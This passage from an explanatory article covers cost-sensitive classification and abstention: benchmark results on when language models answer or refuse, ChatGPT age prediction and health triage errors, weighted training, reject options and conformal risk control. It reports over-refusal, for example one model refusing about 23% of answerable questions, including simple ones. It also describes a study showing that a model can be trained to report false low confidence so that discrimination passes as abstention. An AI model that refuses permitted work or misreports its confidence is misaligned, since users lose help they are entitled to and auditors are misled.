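If the penalty for a wrong answer is 14, the model needs to be 80% sure to answer rather than refuse. At the median penalty of 2, the threshold is zero, so any guess is at least as good as refusing. These thresholds assume the model knows that the question has an answer. If there is an even chance that the question has none, answering at the median penalty is never better than refusing, even if the model is certain what the answer would be if there were one.

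The researchers tested 20 models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and told them to answer only if they had enough information and were confident. To calculate the overall score, UtilityAUC, the researchers start with a system that refuses everything and gradually replace its refusals with the model's own responses, beginning with those the model ranks highest. They average the value along the way and rescale the result so that 0 is the worst possible score and 1 the best. The table shows eight of the 20 models, including those with the highest and lowest scores.

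| Model | UtilityAUC | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.823 | 62% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.820 | 61% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.779 | 70% | 82% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.773 | 67% | 84% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.748 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 0.735 | 61% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.730 | 75% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.635 | 60% | 59% |

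GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy of all 20 models on answerable questions but a lower overall score than GPT-5. It answered about 1,000 more questions correctly than Gemini 3.6 Flash, but it also answered about 2,200 more that it should have refused. One such question described a woman with trembling hands, gave no diagnosis, and asked which of four drugs was the best treatment. GPT-5.6 Sol chose propranolol and Gemini refused. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in fields where mistakes do little harm, but Gemini's caution became an advantage as mistakes became more harmful.

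Gemini's lead depends partly on choices the researchers made. Half of the questions call for a refusal, which is probably a much larger share than in ordinary use. The ranking also depends on the penalty for a needless refusal. It hardly changes for penalties between 0.5 and 4, but shifts noticeably at 8 and substantially from 16 upwards, with GPT-5.6 Sol moving up. A company whose users have no other source of help could reasonably prefer the model that scored worse.

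Reasoning before answering made models answer more accurately but refuse correctly less often. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 77% of answerable questions correctly, up from 61%, while its correct refusals fell from 79% to 63%. Its overall score rose from 0.699 to 0.732. MiMo V2.5's score fell from 0.748 to 0.691 because its correct refusals dropped from 82% to 58%. The scores of the other two models tested, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus, barely changed.

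Lei and colleagues also asked four models to judge the costs themselves, telling them to consider the consequences of a wrong answer before deciding whether to give one. Compared with no instruction, this raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 0.144 but Qwen3.7 Plus's by only 0.004. Telling the models to refuse when unsure was more reliable, raising all four scores by 0.07 to 0.13.

### ChatGPT's age prediction

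OpenAI makes this kind of judgement for ChatGPT's users by giving them the under-18 version when it is unsure of their age. Its *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* explains that the company puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. OpenAI accepts that asking adults for identification compromises their privacy, but considers this worthwhile.

OpenAI's age prediction system looks at signals such as the topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of the account. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system can override the date of birth a user gave and move someone to the teen version after they have used the adult one. An outside company, Persona, runs the selfie check for adults, and in some countries it asks for a government ID instead or as well.

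Since August 2026, the under-18 version has been a product called ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes extra protections around subjects such as self-harm and violence, a ban on romantic role play, and reminders that discourage students from taking shortcuts on homework. An adult placed in the teen version by mistake gets these restrictions too.

OpenAI's help page says that age prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rates. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the number of minors using ChatGPT at about 100 million a week. The newspaper reported that, for some periods, the system treated 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of them. TechRadar gave no rate for adults stuck in the teen version, and without one, outsiders can't tell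 how many adults OpenAI inconveniences for each minor it protects.

Defaulting to the safer option when a classifier is unsure helps only if that option protects users. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports on tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media. On an account linked to a parent, a tester posing as a 13-year-old talked about cutting herself for 15 minutes without triggering an alert to the parent. Other conversations about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder went on for up to an hour without triggering one.

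A less effective safeguard justifies a higher threshold because it prevents less harm. On the forum, where a miss costs 80, suppose flagging a real threat prevented only half the damage. A correct flag would still leave damage of 40, and the threshold would rise from 20% to 33%.

### Emergency triage

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that advises people how urgently to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 descriptions of patients, each in 16 variants. The service had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

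It underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), recommending that the patient see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It overestimated the urgency in 83 of 128 responses to clearly non-urgent cases (65%), though it sent none of these patients to the emergency department. The researchers suspect a bias towards the middle options, which a general instruction to be more cautious would not fix.

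The 52% figure comes from only four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test on strokes and other textbook emergencies, the service made no such errors in 128 responses.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four descriptions to six other models. With the original prompt, the models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the descriptions in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they kept the new wording but asked for a single letter. Every free-text error was advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and most answers about these emergencies told the patient to go to the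 emergency department if, say, a glucose reading was high. A physician who checked a sample of the answers did not agree with the original study that the asthma cases required the emergency department, so part of the disagreement, as with Douglas's rat livers, was over how to label the cases.

In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues ask whether ChatGPT Health failed to recognise emergencies or gave too little weight to missing them. The service reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, so they tested that model and several others on the original cases. Each model gave a probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, a recommendation. For a randomly chosen pair of one emergency and one non-emergency, every model gave the emergency the higher probability at least 95% of the time. But ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The other model families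 caught 94% to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. This suggests that poor weighing of the errors explains much of the problem but not all of it, since a change in weighing alone should also have produced more needless referrals. The researchers acknowledge that the service may not have weighed the errors in any consistent way. They also couldn't test the service itself, whose instructions OpenAI has not disclosed.

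The default balance still varies between products. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 8% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Few patients would know these rates when choosing a chatbot.

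### What too much caution costs

Cautious errors can also harm patients, because needless referrals use up staff and beds. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* notes that these referrals can worsen crowding in emergency departments, which is associated with worse outcomes for patients. A false positive for one patient can therefore delay care for another who is in danger.

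Too many false alarms can also make people pay less attention to all alarms, which is known as alert fatigue. Suppose the forum's moderators review every flag, and 200 of 10,000 messages are threats. A strict cut-off catches 160 threats and produces 200 false alarms. A more cautious one catches 190 threats but produces 2,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in ten is real. If the moderators start to skim and overlook a fifth of the flagged threats, they will stop only 152, fewer than with the strict cut-off. The standard formula leaves out this effect because it gives every false positive the same weight, no matter how many there are.

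Needless refusals are errors too. The published UtilityBench rates imply that Gemini 3.6 Flash refused about 23% of the answerable questions and GPT-5.6 Sol about 3%. Gemini refused to answer when evidence counts as hearsay, which is a standard legal definition. It also refused to answer what two drinks had in common, although the text it was given described both as cocktails. The penalty for a wrong answer to the cocktail question was only 1.07, so even a guess would have been better than refusing under the benchmark's formula.

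These burdens may fall mostly on one group. Suppose members of one community on the forum often joke in violent slang, and a well-calibrated classifier gives 1,000 of their messages a 25% chance of being threats. With a threshold of 20%, the forum holds back all 1,000, of which 750 are harmless. It holds back none from another community whose messages score 5%. Raising the first community's threshold above 25% would let the harmless messages through, but also 250 threats, many of them perhaps aimed at members of that community. The forum can't tell from the error costs of 20 and 80 alone whether that would be fairer.

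Such differences can be hard to detect even when researchers look for them. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, but the data were compatible with a rate anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients. With age prediction, the adults most likely to be mistaken for minors are presumably those whose habits resemble a teenager's, and the appeal is hardest for people who have no government ID or don't want to send a company a picture of their face.

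## Should unequal costs go into training or into the threshold?

Once the forum's owners have agreed on costs of 20 for a needless flag and 80 for a miss, their developers can either penalize misses more heavily during training, or train the classifier to estimate probabilities as accurately as possible and then flag everything above 20%. For most ordinary classifiers, moving the threshold is the better default, because it keeps the probabilities usable and needs no retraining when the costs change.

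### Putting the costs into training

Developers train most classifiers by minimising a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are on labelled examples. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. If the model gives a real threat a 10% probability of being a threat, the loss is 2.3, and if it gives 90%, the loss is 0.1. In cost-weighted training, developers multiply the loss on each example by a weight for its class. A miss on the forum is four times as bad as a needless flag, so threats get a weight of 4, and the loss of 2.3 becomes 9.2.

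Resampling changes the training data instead. Developers duplicate examples of one class (oversampling) or discard examples of the other (undersampling). Elkan proved how far to go. To make a learner that uses a threshold of p₀ behave as if its threshold were p*, multiply the number of negative examples by

[p* / (1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀) / p₀].

Standard learners use a threshold of 0.5, which makes the second factor 1, so the forum's threshold of 0.2 gives 0.2/0.8, or a quarter. From 200 threats and 9,800 harmless messages, the developers should keep every threat and a random 2,450 of the harmless messages. This works because a group of messages that are each 20% likely to be threats has four harmless messages for every threat. After the developers discard three-quarters of the harmless ones, the group has one for every threat, and the learner gives each message a 50% probability of being a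 threat.

Many developers make the two classes equal in size because they assume learning algorithms work better that way. On the forum, this would mean keeping only 200 harmless messages, or 1 in 49. By Elkan's formula, that sets the threshold at 2%, as if a miss were 49 times as bad as a needless flag. Nobody chose that ratio, which is just the number of harmless messages per threat.

In 1999, Domingos proposed a third method, MetaCost, which changes the training labels. It trains many copies of a classifier on random samples of the data and combines their outputs into a probability for each training example. It then gives each example the label with the lowest expected cost and trains one final classifier on the new labels. MetaCost would relabel a harmless forum message as a "threat" if the combined probability of a threat were 30%.

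MetaCost works with any learner and any number of classes. In Domingos's tests, it almost always led to much lower costs than the same learner trained without costs or with either of two forms of resampling. A tougher comparison would have been with applying the costs directly to the copies' combined probabilities, which should produce similar results, according to the University of Waikato's *Metacost*, the documentation for a software version. MetaCost's advantage over that method is that it produces a single classifier, which runs faster and may be easier to interpret.

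### Why the two approaches agree in theory

Suppose a message has a true probability q of being a threat, and threats have a weight of w in training. The prediction that minimises the expected weighted loss is

wq / (wq + 1 − q).

With a weight of 4, the best prediction for a message with a true probability of 5% is 17%, and for one with a true probability of 20% it is 50%. A cost-weighted model with the usual cut-off of 50% therefore flags the same messages as an unweighted model with a cut-off of 20%. This assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent every probability correctly.

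Elkan proved the resampling formula but advised against relying on it. A Bayesian classifier learns a separate description of each class, so resampling changes little except its estimate of the base rate. Training a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, produces mostly the same questions whatever the class proportions. Elkan recommended training on the data as they are and calculating the best decision from the estimated probabilities. If those probabilities are too extreme but rank the cases correctly, developers can find a suitable cut-off by testing different values on labelled data.

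### What resampling does to probabilities

Cost-weighted training and resampling both inflate the predicted probabilities of the favoured class. Developers who know the weight can reverse the formula to correct them, for example by turning the model's 50% back into 20%. This correction assumes that the model learned the inflated probabilities accurately, which it may not have.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) measured the damage to calibration on five public datasets with two kinds of tree-based model. On a dataset with 70 common cases for each rare one, undersampling raised the expected calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training sets left after undersampling, but some of the error would occur even with plenty of data, because balancing the classes at that ratio turns a true probability of 1% into a predicted 41%.

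SMOTE, the best-known oversampling method, did much less harm, adding about 0.009 to the error. It creates new rare cases by placing points between an existing rare case and a similar one. Liu found that the formula that corrects for undersampling doesn't work for SMOTE, because the new points change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) found in *Tipping the Balance* that resampling did not make models better at telling the classes apart, a benefit that might have justified poorer calibration. Using ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, they trained each model on the original data and again after equalising the classes in three ways. The chance that a model ranked a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it fell by 0.002 with random oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with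 SMOTE. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

Supporters of resampling can point to hundreds of favourable comparisons, but independent studies found that the gains shrink when researchers use a strong learner and tune the threshold. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 methods of the SMOTE family and found that new methods beat plain SMOTE in 79% of the decided comparisons in the papers that introduced them. The review also estimates that 37% of applications resample the data before setting aside a test set. Invented training cases can then be near-copies of test cases, which inflates the results.

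How much of the damage developers can repair is less clear. Liu found that one round of recalibration, which adjusts a finished model's scores to match observed frequencies, cut the calibration error by up to 66%. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration didn't fully work. Either way, a developer who undersamples and then recalibrates discards data to get probabilities that ordinary training could have provided.

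### Why weights can fade in large networks

A cost weight matters in training only if the model has to accept one kind of error to avoid another. A large neural network often doesn't have to, because it can classify every training example correctly.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relationship. For each of 17 weightings, Byrd and Lipton took the majority vote of nine networks. These majority votes agreed on 82% of test images on average, while single networks that differed only in their random starting points agreed on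 78%.

Weights can still have an effect in ordinary practice, because few developers train for so long. Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, a language model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four passes through the data, and its most heavily weighted versions took over 100 passes to settle. Penalising large parameter values also preserved some of the weights' effect. But the classifier's caution then depends on the size of the penalty and when training stops, neither of which is related to the cost of a miss. Discarding examples of one class still had a clear effect.

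Later work has mostly confirmed this account. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained mathematically why the effect of the weights fades. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that weights corrected for a rare class in traditional models but made no difference in deep networks.

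Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied the early stage of training, where weights do help. They trained a small network on images of four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training eventually reaches the same solution with or without weights.

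Weights also keep their effect when developers retrain only the last layer of a large network, which has relatively few parameters. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the weight that minimises the error rate of whichever class does worse. Let r be the ratio of common to rare examples, π the share of rare examples, and δ the number of parameters per training example. For idealised data and a squared loss, the best weight is

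r + (r − 1) × δ / (2π − δ).

If 20% of the examples are from the rare class and there is one parameter for every five examples, the usual weight of 4 on rare examples is too small to equalise the two error rates, and the best weight is 7. If the number of parameters per example is more than twice the rare class's share of the examples, no weight can equalise them. A developer who weights by cost is aiming for the lowest expected cost instead of equal error rates, but could easily face a similar problem, where the stated cost ratio doesn't make the classifier as cautious as intended.

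Moving the threshold is also difficult when a network fits every training example, because its probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1. Developers should recalibrate the network on separate data before applying a cut-off of 20%.

### "Misaligned by Design"

Even if the effect of the weights doesn't fade, they may make a model learn less. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested the common assumption that a model serves its users best when its training loss reflects their costs.

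They trained a neural network on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or none, and fine-tuned another type of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of everyday images. In most tests, they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other during training. They then trained the same network without weights, multiplied its output probabilities by the same weights, and rescaled them to add up to 1. They ran each version five times and judged both by the weighted loss, which weighted training tries to minimise.

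The table shows the averages. A lower loss is better. The last two columns show a score for the final classifications, with correct answers weighted by class, so higher is better.

| Class with extra weight | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights applied afterwards | Reduction | Score, weights in training | Score, weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 | 0.309 |
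| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All X-ray classes, rarer ones more | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 | 0.969 |

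Applying the weights after training gave a lower average loss in every test. In every test except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. For pneumonia, its loss was lower after every pass through the data, including the early ones, so the weights' effect fading during training can't explain the result.

Autor and colleagues explain this by noting that a training loss rewards both learning how likely each class is and choosing what to predict given that knowledge. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia, the best prediction is 97.7% for a patient with a 30% chance of the disease and 99.3% for a patient with a 60% chance. The model therefore gains very little by learning to tell these patients apart, and much less than it would without weights.

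This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. At a ratio of 99 to 1, a doctor should act at a probability of 1%, so the difference between 30% and 60% doesn't affect the decision. The researchers acknowledge that the weighted loss rewards learning more strongly at very low probabilities, which is where this decision is made. Another possible cause is noise. Only about 0.3% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, so a weight of 99 puts over a fifth of the total weight on a couple of hundred training images.

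The researchers consider a related statistical explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise. They reject it because the unweighted model did worse than the weighted one when they left its probabilities unadjusted. But unadjusted probabilities would do badly on a weighted loss however much the model had learned, so this comparison doesn't rule out the explanation.

The practical benefit is also smaller than you would expect from the losses. Classification scores improved by about 6% for pneumonia and 0.1% for cats, but didn't change for cardiomegaly or infiltration. Three of the researchers had earlier found only a small effect on a yes-or-no version of the pneumonia task. For a two-class problem like the forum's, the study is better evidence that weighted training is unnecessary than that it does serious harm.

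### When cost-weighted training is still worthwhile

Byrd and Lipton note that weights have well-known benefits for models too simple to fit the data. A straight line fitted to points on a curve must miss some of them, and the weights determine which. Similarly, a small keyword-based classifier on the forum can't give accurate probabilities for every kind of message, so it may do better if training concentrates its mistakes where they do little harm.

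Rare classes can also justify weights or resampling, because some learning algorithms would otherwise ignore them. Elkan says that C4.5, a popular decision-tree program, often simplifies its tree until every case falls in the common class. Moving the threshold can't help then, because every case has the same score. Elkan prefers to fix this by simplifying the tree less. Weights are also a reasonable choice for a network that will train only briefly, given Zhao and Thrampoulidis's results.

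Costs that differ from case to case don't require special training if the developers know them before each decision, as a bank knows the size of a card payment. But some costs become clear only after the decision. Suppose certain forum messages have a 15% chance of being threats, and missing one of these threats costs 200 instead of the usual 80. If the developers haven't noticed what these messages have in common, a threshold of 20% will let them through at an expected cost of 30 each, when flagging them would cost 17. Weighting each past threat in the training data by the harm it did would teach the model to flag such messages. A second model that predicts the harm could achieve the same result.

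### How to score the result

Developers can settle most of these questions for their own classifier by training it both ways and comparing the total cost of its errors on new data. Accuracy is a poor substitute for total cost. Intharah and colleagues cite the mammography data that motivated SMOTE, on which a decision tree was about 97% accurate, while calling every case healthy would have been 97.68% accurate.

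F1, another common measure, is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. It ignores harmless messages that the system lets through, so a system can't score well by flagging nothing. But, like accuracy, it counts a miss and a needless flag equally. The table compares three ways to handle 10,000 forum messages, of which 200 are threats.

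| System | Threats caught | Needless flags | Accuracy | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 0 | 16,000 |
| System A | 120 | 30 | 98.9% | 0.69 | 7,000 |
| System B | 180 | 150 | 98.3% | 0.68 | 4,600 |

Accuracy and F1 both rank system A above system B, although A's errors cost about 50% more. F2, a variant of F1 that gives misses four times the weight of false positives, would rank B higher here. But F2 measures cost relative to the number of threats caught, so its ranking of two systems can still differ from a ranking by total cost.

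Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, propose a weighted accuracy that always gives the same ranking as total cost when each type of error has a fixed cost. It is

(w × TP + (1 − w) × TN) / (w × P + (1 − w) × N),

where TN is the number of true negatives, P and N are the numbers of actual positives and negatives, and w is c_FN / (c_FN + c_FP). In their example, a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive and 20% of cases are positive. A classifier that always answers "negative" is 80% accurate, and one that catches three-quarters of the positives is 65% accurate. Their weighted accuracies are about 30% and 71%.

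The absolute numbers can still make a system look better than it is. On the forum, flagging nothing has a weighted accuracy of 92.5%, compared with 97.8% for system B. System B's 71% reduction in cost relative to flagging nothing is more informative.

The test data also need a realistic share of positives. If half the messages in a test set are threats, but only 2% of messages on the forum are, the total cost will include far too many misses. Lombardo and colleagues correct this by reweighting the results, which here means counting each threat as 0.04 of a message and each harmless message as 1.96. If the owners can't agree on exact costs, developers can average the weighted accuracy over the range of costs the owners consider plausible.

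## When should a classifier decline to decide?

So far, the forum's system has had to flag each message or let it through. It could also pass doubtful messages to a moderator, as a doctor in Pauker and Kassirer's model can order a test before deciding on treatment. But moderators' time costs money, so the owners need to know which messages are worth reviewing.

### Chow's rule

Under the rule C. K. Chow proposed in 1970, a classifier should abstain when the expected cost of deciding exceeds the cost of abstaining, as *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains. Chow treated both kinds of error as equally bad. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the thresholds for unequal costs.

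Suppose a review costs c and the moderator always reaches the right answer. Reviewing a message is cheaper than letting it through when c < p × c_FN, and cheaper than flagging it when c < (1 − p) × c_FP. Both are true when

c / c_FN < p < 1 − c / c_FP.

With the forum's error costs of 20 and 80 and a review cost of 10, the lower limit is 10/80 = 0.125 and the upper limit is 1 − 10/20 = 0.5. The system should let through messages scored below 12.5%, flag those above 50%, and send the rest to a moderator. The range sent to a moderator narrows as the review cost rises.

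| Cost of a review | Let through below | Flag above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 75% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 15 | 18.75% | 25% |
| 16 | 20% | 20% |

A review is most valuable at the action threshold of 20%, where flagging a message and letting it through both have an expected cost of 16. A review that costs more than 16 isn't worthwhile for any message. In general, a review is worth at most c_FP × c_FN / (c_FP + c_FN).

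The band is not centred on 50%, so the owners shouldn't simply send moderators the messages whose class is most uncertain. If a review costs 10, the system should automatically flag a message with a 60% chance of being harmful, because flagging it has an expected cost of only 8. It should send a message with a 15% chance of being harmful to a moderator, even though the message is probably harmless, because letting it through has an expected cost of 12.

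*Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (Grandvalet et al., 2008) lets the cost of abstaining depend on the true class. This matters if messages stay visible while they wait for a moderator. Suppose reviewing any message costs 10, and a real threat does another 20 in harm while it waits, for a total of 30. The band of threat probabilities sent to review then shrinks from 12.5–50% to about 17–25%.

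Grandvalet and colleagues also point out that the estimated probabilities need to be accurate only near the two thresholds, where an error can change the decision. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when these estimates are wrong, and separate thresholds for each class can do better. Developers should check both thresholds on labelled data rather than rely on the formula alone.

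### What happens to the cases passed on

A classifier can safely abstain only if undecided cases are then handled safely. Suppose the forum sends messages between 12.5% and 50% to a queue that nobody reads. The forum then has, in effect, a single threshold that its owners didn't choose. If queued messages stay visible, that threshold is 50%, and a message at 40% gets through at an expected cost of 32. If they stay hidden, the threshold is 12.5%, and a harmless message disappears just as if the system had flagged it, except that its author may never get a notice to appeal against.

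A milder form of the same problem occurs when moderators read the queue too slowly. If they have time for only half of the messages in the band, they should review the ones closest to 20%, where a review saves the most. The owners can arrange this by raising c in the formula until the band contains only as many messages as the moderators can handle.

Abstention can also hide discrimination. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that a developer can train a model to report low confidence on chosen cases while remaining accurate overall. A lender, for example, could use such a model to turn away a group of applicants and cite uncertainty as the reason. Rabanser proposes auditing calibration to detect this, because a model trained this way will be right more often than its reported confidence implies. The audit also needs a cryptographic proof that the audited model is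 the one in use.

### Risk and coverage

Chow's rule needs a cost for abstaining, which can be hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. It is hard to say how bad that is compared with a driving error. They prefer El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 approach, in which the developer chooses an acceptable error rate and the classifier decides as many cases as it can within that limit.

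Selective prediction pairs a classifier with a second function that accepts or rejects each of its answers, usually by comparing a confidence score with a cut-off. Coverage is the share of cases accepted, and selective risk is the error rate on those cases. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible cut-off.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested selective prediction on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday images in ten classes. They used the network's highest class probability as its confidence score. Their algorithm used about 5,000 images to search for a cut-off that would keep the true error rate below a target with 99.9% probability. The table shows how the cut-offs performed on another 5,000 or so images.

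| Target error rate | Images classified (coverage) | Error rate on those images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |

The system cut its error rate by about 85% by declining to classify 21 of every 100 images, about 16 of which it would have classified correctly. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much it costs to have someone review those 21 images.

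How quickly the error rate falls depends on how well the confidence score ranks answers. At 60% coverage on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using the network's highest class probability as the score gave an error rate of about 10%. A score based on how much the network's output varied when parts of it were randomly switched off gave an error rate above 20%. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) proves that the ideal score is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common a case like this one is among the classifier's correct answers than among its mistakes. Recalibration often doesn't help. Rabanser explains that calibration alone can't correct a bad ranking, and adjusting scores without changing their order leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged.

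Like accuracy, risk-coverage curves usually count a miss and a needless flag equally. If the forum's system decided only the 9,000 safest-looking messages out of 10,000 and let them all through, it would have 90% coverage and a tiny error rate without flagging any threats.

A lower error rate may also mean that the system abstains more. Grandvalet and colleagues compared two methods on a diabetes dataset, setting the cost of abstaining at 0.45 of an error. One abstained on 7% of patients and misclassified 20%, while the other abstained on 24% and misclassified 14%. The first had a slightly lower average cost, 0.231 compared with 0.247, despite its higher error rate. Owners who can estimate the cost of a review, even roughly, should compare systems by the total cost of errors and reviews.

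### Learning to defer

Chow's rule also assumes that the reviewer is equally good at every case. Suppose a message written in regional slang has a 30% chance of being a threat, and the moderator misses half the threats in that slang. The expected cost of a review is 22, with 10 for the moderator's time and 0.3 × 0.5 × 80 = 12 for possible misses. Flagging the message automatically has an expected cost of 14, so the system should flag it, even though 30% is well inside the review band.

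Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a model to account for the expert's abilities. They treat "defer" as one more answer the model can give. Training penalises both wrong predictions and deferrals of cases that the expert gets wrong. This makes learning to defer a form of cost-sensitive learning, and they provide a loss for it that generalises the one most classifiers use.

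The model can then specialise. If moderators are good at recognising sarcasm but bad at spotting coded threats, a small model does best by concentrating on coded threats and deferring sarcastic messages to the moderators. Together they can outperform either alone.

The drawback is that developers need both the experts' decisions and the right answers for many past cases. The model also learns to rely on those particular experts. If the forum replaces its moderators or doubles their workload, the model will keep deferring based on how accurate moderators were before. For most forums, Chow's rule with a realistic estimate of the moderators' error rate is probably a better place to start.

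### Conformal risk control

Owners may want a guarantee about error rates that doesn't depend on how good the model's probabilities are. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, provide one. On the forum, the method could work as follows:

1. The owners choose a limit, α. Here they want the system to miss at most 10% of threats on average.
2. The developers collect labelled threats that they haven't used in training, say 199 of them.
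3. For each possible cut-off, they count how many of these threats the system would miss, and add one.
4. They use the highest cut-off for which this total, divided by 200, is at most 10%. The system may therefore miss up to 19 of the 199 threats.

The extra miss in the third step stands for the next threat, whose score nobody knows yet. With n calibration cases and a largest possible loss of B, the general condition is

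(n / (n + 1)) × average loss + B / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With only eight labelled threats, even a perfect record gives 1/9, or 11%, so no cut-off would meet the condition and the system would have to flag everything.

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines this to mean that reordering the cases doesn't change their joint distribution. The new threat is then no more likely to be the 200th than the first, so its chance of being missed is at most 20 in 200. The assumption fails if people on the forum start using new slang, or if the developers calibrate on threats that users reported and then apply the cut-off to threats that nobody would report.

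The guarantee holds even with a bad model, but the system becomes less useful. If the model's scores hardly distinguish threats from harmless messages, the threshold will be so low that the system flags nearly everything. The method also ignores the harm from needless flags, so it can't find the threshold that minimizes total harm. It suits owners who must keep one kind of error below a firm limit, perhaps because of a law or a contract.

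The guarantee is also only an average over both the calibration data and the new case, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to limit how much of a growth in the gut a model would miss in medical images, with a target of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have been above 10%. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) points out that the guarantee also doesn't apply to a single decision. A user learns how often the system is wrong in general, but not whether a particular answer is reliable.

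### Two meanings of a 10% error rate

Conformal risk control works only if greater caution can never increase the loss on a case. Misses on the forum meet this condition, because lowering the cut-off can only catch more threats. If the classifier can abstain, whether the condition holds depends on how the developers define the error rate.

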